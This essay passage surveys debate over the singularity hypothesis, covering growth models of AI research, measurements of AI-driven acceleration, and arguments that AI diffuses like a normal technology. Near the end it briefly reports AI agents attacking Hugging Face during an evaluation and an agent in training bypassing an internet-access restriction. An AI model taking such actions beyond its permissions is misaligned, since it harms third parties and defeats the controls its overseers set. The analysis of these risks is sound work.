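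Thorstad writes at one point that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Finding faults in the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom does not make their conclusion false, so his claim also depends on the low probability he gave the hypothesis at the outset. His precedents for that probability include human population and transistors, which grew very fast until something slowed them down. People who disagree with him can reply that babies and transistors did not do the research for the next generation, whereas the hypothesis describes AI systems that would. Neither side has found a way to measure by argument alone whether this difference is large enough to make the precedents a poor guide.

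## Growth models and measured AI progress

Thorstad and his opponents disagree about how quickly research gets harder and how much of it machines will do. Economists have tried to estimate both. They began with industries such as chip-making and in the last few years have applied the same methods to AI.

### Research productivity

Research productivity is the progress obtained from a fixed amount of research input. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured it by dividing an industry's growth rate by its effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and wages. Thorstad's figure for computer chips comes from their work. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed to achieve this rose more than eighteenfold. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017),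 which covers an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year.

The decline in progress per researcher depends on measuring progress in percentages, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* called an odd baseline. If progress is measured in transistors, as in the discussion of Bostrom's equation, researchers in the 2010s achieved far more per person than those in the 1970s.

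Both descriptions are correct. To decide which matters for an intelligence explosion, we need to know what better technology does for research.

### The growth equation

Economists who study this question often use a version of the following equation:

g = θS<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

- A is the level of the technology. For AI software, it is usually efficiency, so that when A doubles, half the computing power gives the same result.
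- g is the yearly growth rate of A.
- S is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- λ is the benefit of extra research input. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 percent more, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If S stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>.

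Diminishing returns are unusually mild in chips, the standard example of them. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at a fairly steady rate. If λ is 1, the eighteenfold rise in research input must have cancelled out the growing difficulty, so 2<sup>21β</sup> = 18 and β is about 0.2. Each doubling therefore made the next one only about 15 percent harder. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which makes further growth eight times as hard after each doubling.

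In most industries, including maize breeding, progress does not supply more researchers. But if AI systems did all the research on AI software, a company that doubled its software's efficiency could run twice as many of these systems on the same chips. S would then rise in proportion to A, and the equation would become g = θA<sup>λ−β</sup>, with a new constant θ. The next table is based on the assumptions that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes a year.

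| β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 14 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. When β is 0.8, research input grows fast enough to outweigh this, and A would become infinite after 7.7 years if nothing else intervened. When β is 1.2, progress continues but slows down. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. In this model, the outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ. It would be hard to tell early on which case applies, because after two doublings the fastest and slowest rows are only about three months apart.

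Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called the return to research. Software progress speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and AI does all the research. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good public records, and above 1 for some other programs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) used such estimates to argue that the ratio for AI could well exceed 1. In a companion paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

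With λ at 1 and a first doubling of one year, ten doublings take about two and a half years at the top of that range and about 18,000 years at the bottom. The historical data are poor, because nobody knows exactly how many people worked on each improvement. AI researchers also got much more computing power for their experiments over the same years, and an estimate that ignores this overstates the researchers' contribution.

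### Bottlenecks and substitution

The calculation above assumes that a company can double its research by doubling the number of researchers. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If the number of chips stays the same, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If a taxi firm needs one driver per taxi, σ is 0, because extra drivers are useless without extra taxis. A fixed input eventually limits output when σ is below 1, however much of the other input a firm adds, but not when σ is 1 or more.

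In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to automation. If σ is below 1, essential tasks that are hard to improve determine how fast the economy grows, even if machines do everything else almost for free. They also showed that growth can explode if machines take over every task in research. Their paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't show whether the conditions for an explosion hold.

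*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit while people still do some of the tasks. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, computing power is unlimited, and people move to the remaining tasks. Research can then speed up by at most a factor of

1/(1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

The right-hand column below applies this formula with α at 90 percent and σ measuring substitution between tasks. The middle column is a separate calculation, which assumes that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and compute initially accounts for half of research spending.

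| σ | Greatest speed-up with fixed chips | Greatest speed-up with people doing 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 10 billion times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Thorstad's example is a hundred-day project that includes ten days of work AI cannot shorten. This is the case in the right-hand column where σ is 0. If σ were even moderately higher, the same bottleneck would still allow an enormous speed-up, so a critic needs to estimate σ as well as identify a bottleneck.

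In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were replacing other inputs across the economy. If they were, productivity growth should accelerate and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests found no sign of an approaching singularity, and the trends that did point toward one would have taken roughly a century to reach it. His data came mostly from the United States and ended before modern language models. National statistics could also miss a feedback loop confined to a few AI companies.

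Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive and considered such growth plausible, but they thought confidence in it was unjustified. They left some questions open, including physical bottlenecks, and did not provide a new estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted strongly towards compute, which gives a σ of about 2.6. This suggests that researchers and compute can replace each other quite easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

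Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of experiments. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as the newest models, a company with ten times the compute may still run no more experiments than before. With this change, they estimated σ at about 0, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips. The same data therefore support both extremes of the table, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be. They acknowledge that their figures for research compute and wages are weak. Even a good estimate would come from companies that hire a few hundred people at a time, so it might not hold for a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers.

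### Measuring what AI can do

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It defines an AI system's time horizon as the human completion time of tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months later. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

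This is clear evidence of acceleration, but the chart can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks give no reliable figures beyond that length.

The length of the tasks an AI can complete is not a measure of its intelligence either. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that AI agents may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each hour of a task. An agent with a 10 percent chance of failure per hour completes about half of all six-and-a-half-hour tasks. If engineers cut its failure rate to 5 percent, its horizon rises to thirteen and a half hours, although its ideas may be no better. Making fewer mistakes is valuable in research, but a longer horizon does not show that an agent can think of experiments it would not have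 thought of a year earlier.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score has risen faster since 2024 than before, but Epoch's September figures show a fairly steady rise of about 14 points a year over the latest two years. The choice of scale matters here too, because each tenfold increase in training compute has added roughly 15 points. A steady rise in the index has therefore accompanied exponential growth in the resources behind it. Thorstad made a similar point about chess and weather forecasting.

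### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic says that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Here, "leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks.

Claude's share of research work may differ from its contribution to progress. If Claude could do 26 percent of research tasks instantly but could not help with the rest, the formula above implies that research would become at most 1.35 times as fast when σ is 0, and 1.8 times as fast when σ is 0.5. In practice, Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, so the real effect could be larger.

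People are still a bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents directed by its employees worked six times as many hours as the employees by August 2026, but the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If employees could answer at once, the same agents might do up to five times as much. Some of the waiting is harmless, because an employee may leave six agents open and attend to whichever looks most interesting. Setting up and supervising AI systems also accounted for 22 percent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 percent the previous autumn.

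Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a good next step in AI research, an ability close to the sense of relevance that Dreyfus thought computers would lack. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's finding that Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project. But the result is some evidence against the view that AI will continue to lack research judgement.

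In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside study of whether all this makes a company's models improve faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with staff, and that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

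METR cautioned that the index behind the estimate may exaggerate general improvement because it consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying they protected commercial secrets and kept other companies from learning how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

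The result doesn't fit easily with Epoch's steady trend. Epoch tests publicly known models from all companies, whereas METR saw results for unreleased models at one company, so an acceleration could appear in METR's data first. Or Anthropic's index may overstate the acceleration. Another year of releases should help settle this.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

A company can double its pace of progress once without starting an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes three often-confused ideas. Research is automatable when AI could do it as well and as cheaply as people. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI alone can keep raising the growth rate, with no increase in chips or staff. In an intelligence explosion, as the paper defines it, capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Good inferred an explosion directly from automatable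 research.

The same growth equation gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues start with the return to research. AI software has become about three times as efficient each year, by one estimate, and research input has also roughly tripled annually. The two have grown at about the same rate, so the return is about 1. Research input therefore has to double each time software efficiency doubles, or growth will slow.

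On Epoch's index, doubling the efficiency of AI software is worth about 4.5 points. For those points to double research effort, each would have to raise it by about 17 percent. (The researchers give this threshold as 15 percent because they use a logarithmic approximation.) To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Around the time Sonnet came out, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Mythos Preview, a model from the same period as Opus 4.8, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48 percent, which is too little to sustain the acceleration.

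The researchers call this a rough calculation, and changing either of two inputs changes the result substantially. They suspect that four times is too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported their own gains as 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. The table gives the strength of the loop in four cases. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the strength is above 1.

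| Yearly gain in software efficiency | AI doubles research effort | AI quadruples research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Three of the four combinations are below the threshold and the fourth is above it. This suggests that the loop is probably too weak at present, though not by a wide margin. The researchers expect it to be getting stronger, because a given improvement in AI helps research more now than it did a few years ago.

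Self-reports are a particularly weak part of the evidence. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Diario Popular reported that in informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Over 16 points of the index, the threshold is roughly a twelvefold gain, so the highest of these answers, taken literally, would put the loop at about the threshold. But an employee who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments, and METR's estimate of the company's overall pace was far lower.

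METR's finding is compatible with a loop below the threshold. A loop with a strength of 0.56 returns 56 percent of each gain as a further gain, then 56 percent of that, and so on. Including the original gain, the total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original. If the other inputs kept growing steadily, capabilities would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would with no help from AI, then continue at that pace. Anthropic's speed-up is therefore about what a fairly strong loop would produce without causing runaway growth by itself.

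*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. According to the paper, AI could pass this threshold before anyone notices progress accelerating, and progress can be fast for other reasons even when the number is below 1.

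Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI eventually makes that step free, the total cost halves but can't fall any further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also cite evidence that many improvements in AI software help mainly with very large models. A company with a fixed number of chips might therefore discover better methods but lack the chips to benefit from them.

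They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but not at much else. AI that improves AI software might not learn to run a hospital any sooner. Chalmers's argument about G and H allowed for this kind of uneven explosion, and the researchers think it is more likely in the near term than a general one.

### Thorstad's doubts after the measurements

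The new data count most against the low probability Thorstad gave the singularity hypothesis before looking at the arguments for it. Unlike his precedents, population and transistors, AI systems now do some of the research on their successors, and at one company they seem to account for most of a large acceleration. But the data show faster progress for only a year, while the hypothesis predicts growth that continues until machines exceed people by orders of magnitude.

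All these estimates put β above zero, which supports his point that ideas get harder to find. But that point alone no longer settles much, because the return to research in AI software could be above or below 1. His doubts about bottlenecks hold up better. Anthropic's agents spend most of their time waiting for people, and nobody knows whether σ for chips and researchers is closer to 0 or 2.6. The measurements hardly affect his argument about physical limits.

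Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power also fits the data, since Epoch's index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. But the strength of the feedback loop does not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If Epoch doubled every score on its index, each point would be worth half as much research, but a given improvement in software would add twice as many points, so its effect on research would be the same. Economists can therefore ask whether AI research will accelerate without deciding what it means for one machine to be ten percent more intelligent than another.

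This helps people who expect acceleration, because they no longer need the single quantity that critics said did not exist. But the loop concerns progress in AI research, so they would need further evidence to conclude that the result is a superintelligence.

### Has the singularity begun?

Several leaders of AI companies have said or implied that the singularity has begun. The most quoted remark is Sam Altman's. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman "Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz" dedi*, traces it to an episode of the podcast Relentless published on 25 July 2026, about 16 minutes and 46 seconds in. The host, Ti Morse, had asked what drives technology executives. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman answered that he was doing the most important thing he could imagine, that "we are now in the singularity", and that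 ten years earlier this had been a far-off dream that people discussed at lunch, not very seriously. He gave no measurement and did not mention machines that design their successors.

Altman was more careful in writing. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he declared that "the takeoff has started", but Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman explicitly distinguished this from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

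Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July, with a link but no argument. The post came three days before the podcast episode appeared, although Shivam presents it as an endorsement of Altman's view. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity itself is still ahead.

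Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast that is easier to test in the 4 May 2026 issue of his newsletter *Import AI*. He gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would fulfil an important part of Good's idea, but it would not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion.

For philosophers such as Chalmers and Thorstad, a singularity requires much more than rapid progress. Machines must improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than any human. By this definition, the singularity has not happened. By late 2026 there was evidence of acceleration at one company, but METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. No one had built a machine as far above the cleverest human as that person is above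 a mouse. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) notes that current models still depend on objectives, training methods and computing infrastructure that people provide.

Altman could reply that he meant only that the process has started. This is harder to refute, because a feedback loop can pass its threshold before anyone sees the effects, but it would be equally hard for Altman to know that the loop had passed it. Most available estimates put the loop below the threshold, and a steep stretch of an exponential curve is not evidence that the loop has crossed it.

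Anthropic described its position less boldly to investors, who can sue over false statements in the prospectus for its first sale of shares. The latest version is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company's draft treats "Powerful AI", which can exceed top human experts in nearly all intellectual fields, as something still to come. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus discusses recursive self-improvement as a risk, and adds that AI does not yet have this capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" as the core of the company's business plan. A company has reasons to make its plans sound exciting and plausible to investors, so the prospectus is weak evidence that the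 loop will close, but it suggests that Anthropic did not think the loop had already closed.

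## Can society adapt to advanced AI?

If Anthropic's systems began to improve themselves without help, everyone else would still experience the results through employers, hospitals, courts and electricity companies. Some critics of the singularity accept that AI may improve quickly, but think these institutions would keep the world from changing nearly as fast.

### A surge instead of a singularity

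The philosopher Max More made this objection in 1998, although he expected human-level AI and hoped to become a superintelligence himself. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of short replies to Vinge, he said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" and questioned two assumptions. The first was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI almost automatically. More pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. The second was that the world would change completely within weeks of a superintelligence appearing. More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would have to wait for experiments to finish. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work.

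Max More thought that a few superintelligences would make little difference to the economy. This view looks weaker now, since a company with one capable AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow. But he also considered millions of very fast minds working together, and predicted swift improvements but no break in history.

The economist Robin Hanson added in the same collection that faster thinking gives a one-time cut in the cost of some kinds of production, so world output jumps but need not grow any faster afterwards. That is right for a single improvement, but the intelligence explosion is supposed to be a series of improvements, each leading to the next.

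Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, thought that large corporations are superhuman intelligences that already work on improving themselves. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) discusses his example of the chip-maker Intel, where tens of thousands of engineers use huge numbers of the company's own chips to design the next ones. The result has been Moore's law, which is an impressive rate of improvement but not a runaway one.

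But better AI could add to an AI company's research staff, as in the previous section's growth models, whereas better chips don't give Intel more engineers. Naam's example therefore shows that self-improvement can stay steady while people do an essential part of the work, but it is much weaker evidence about a company where they no longer do.

Naam also argued that the difficulty of designing intelligence grows faster than linearly, and he used protein folding to show how badly some problems scale. Gwern counters this example with AlphaFold. An exact calculation may be infeasible for a large protein, but biologists mostly needed good predictions for proteins that occur in nature.

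The novelist Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that even a slow takeoff could be bad. He imagined a single human-level AI growing over twenty years into a civilisation of AIs that all thought faster than people and had different goals. Humans would then probably lose control of the future, even if no machine had ever improved itself rapidly.

### From invention to diffusion

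Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known modern version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal even though both transformed the world. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species.

*Lab vs. Life* describes the four stages that, in its account, each advance has to pass through. Narayanan gives examples from software in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk about the essay.

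| Stage | What happens | Example | Typical causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products | A code editor with AI | Unreliability, rare cases, safety testing |
| Adoption | People and firms start using them | Individuals make simple apps | Users have to learn new habits |
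| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change | Software tailored to each person | Regulation, liability, the need for many people to agree |

The gap between a method and a product can be wide. Prospect mentions that hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often fail in real use. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested one used by hundreds of American hospitals and found that it missed two-thirds of patients who developed sepsis. Self-driving cars took longer than their makers expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

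People are also slow to use AI capabilities they already have. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were a large technical advance. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that nearly a year after the models' release, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what.

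Electricity is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half in 1919. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, which they would have had to do however good the motors were.

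In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he still expected AI's effects to take decades, not months or years. Mounk recalled a technologist who pointed at a green field in 2017 and promised that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. He also objected, fairly, that a technology on the scale of electricity does not sound normal. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title than "AI as Normal Technology" in an ideal world, but doubted that it would have conveyed the contrast with superintelligence.

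### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a reduction that Dreyfus and Searle did not address. Writers on the singularity often reason as if enough problem-solving ability would bring everything else with it. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI can have a great deal of ability, but they deny that ability alone determines what a society can do. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they replace "intelligence" with "capability", meaning what a system can do, and "power", meaning how far it can change the world around it. For example, a chess program that can beat anyone can enter a tournament only if the organisers allow it.

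Many limits on AI's power are therefore outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write ten times as much, the judge has ten times as much to read, and the verdict comes no sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor name legal services as a field where such arms races can cancel the gains from AI. Adoption can also be slow. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although better equipment has existed for years.

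Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans question whether people should think of a large model as an individual mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they group such models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows it all. A large model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing for other people to use. On this view, a model's effects depend on the institutions people build around it, much as the effects of print came to depend on editors, publishers and libraries.

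Farrell and Shalizi returned to the theme in a 2026 essay, excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They complain that prophets of general AI treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. This resembles the earlier complaint that technologists reduce social problems to technical ones.

Unlike libraries, however, AI agents can carry out plans, and they now work for hours on assigned tasks. Bureaucracies are a better comparison, because they also consist of rules and stored information, and they act in the world, sometimes against the wishes of the people who set them up. So a social technology may still be hard to control.

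### Replies from people who expect faster change

One reply is that AI could handle its own deployment. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that groups of people found companies and go to the moon without angels to assign them tasks, and expects future groups of AI systems to manage without human help in the same way. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system as able as a good manager could do the redesign itself or start a competing factory.

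An experienced software engineer who moves to a new country can be useful within weeks, without anyone reorganising the economy around her, but an immigrant surgeon may wait years for a licence, however good she is. An AI system that could do everything a person can do would presumably also spread quickly through jobs like software engineering and slowly through jobs like surgery.

Competition should also speed up adaptation. A new firm designed around AI can take an old firm's customers instead of persuading it to change. This works for translation or advertising, where customers can leave, but not for air traffic control or the courts.

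Earlier societies also had decades to adjust, which may matter. An electric motor in 1919 did much the same job as one in 1899, so what a factory owner learned slowly was still useful. Someone who spends two years reorganising an office around one AI system may find it obsolete when she finishes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They note that high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet, whereas new AI capabilities arrive at once and require a decision each time. If so, society could adapt badly in many ways even if AI spreads slowly.

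*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is a normal technology. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But even after a gradual start, AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention did.

### Exchanges with the authors of AI 2027

About two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. The two camps have debated repeatedly since. When Alexander criticised the normal-technology essay, he was surprised that it barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical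 design cannot overcome the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

They also disagreed about how far AI could exceed human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters. For Narayanan and Kapoor this misses the point, because they are comparing AI with teams that have training, data and computers, and such teams keep getting better. There is now some evidence against their prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters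 and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't obviously against one's interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction as they worded it, but it does make the prediction look less likely to hold.

Kokotajlo's record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on a different point, that a machine's abilities alone do not determine what a society does with it. They call the predictions about technology in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, eerily accurate. Its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

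Members of both groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will arrive. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

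### Adoption, output and jobs

About 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in November 2025, and about 22 percent in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August. If adoption follows an S-curve that ends with every firm using AI, this pace would bring it to half of firms around the end of 2029 and to 90 percent around 2035. Two data points are a poor basis for a curve, as the disputes over Kurzweil's charts showed, but they suggest that adoption will take years, which is faster than factories electrified and far slower than a takeoff.

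A yes-or-no question about AI use also counts a firm that occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with over a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Well under half of the firms surveyed reported any effect on profits.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang traced the effect of AI on software from coding to releases and downloads. According to MIT Sloan's account of their work (September 2026), coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. One explanation is that software also has to be designed, tested and approved. If coding had been a little over a third of the work, and programmers did it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took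 as long as before, releases would rise by 30 percent. Downloads may not have risen to match because people have limited use for new apps.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but it doesn't apply well to AI laboratories. An AI company that writes software for its own experiments is also the user of that software, so it needs no downloads or new customers, and few outside approvals. Its progress depends on the feedback loop and the chip shortage described in the previous section, which Census figures don't measure. The company could in principle develop several generations of AI while most firms were still working out how to use the first.

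The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) compared American firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer beginners. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched workers' answers about chatbots to official pay records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024.

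Programming, one of the most exposed occupations, had also gone through a hiring boom that ended when interest rates rose in 2022, so AI may not explain the whole gap. If AI explains much of it, the pattern makes sense, because leaving a junior post empty requires no redesign and is among the quickest adjustments an employer can make. The young people who lose out don't make that decision.

### Pauses, accords and laws

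AI companies themselves slowed down several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked the software platform Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) records that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access. OpenAI then said it would stop other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and Reuters reported that it had shelved an October release. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

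This looks like the kind of adaptation Narayanan and Kapoor hope for, since people noticed a problem and imposed a limit from outside the system. But the attack on Hugging Face came from agents taking part in an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks appear when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and here the harm came before deployment. They could answer that connecting an agent to the internet already counts as deploying it. In that case, much deployment happens inside laboratories, where customers, employers and courts cannot slow it down.

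The companies also chose when to stop and for how long. In February Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competitive pressure puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, as it does slow adopters. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

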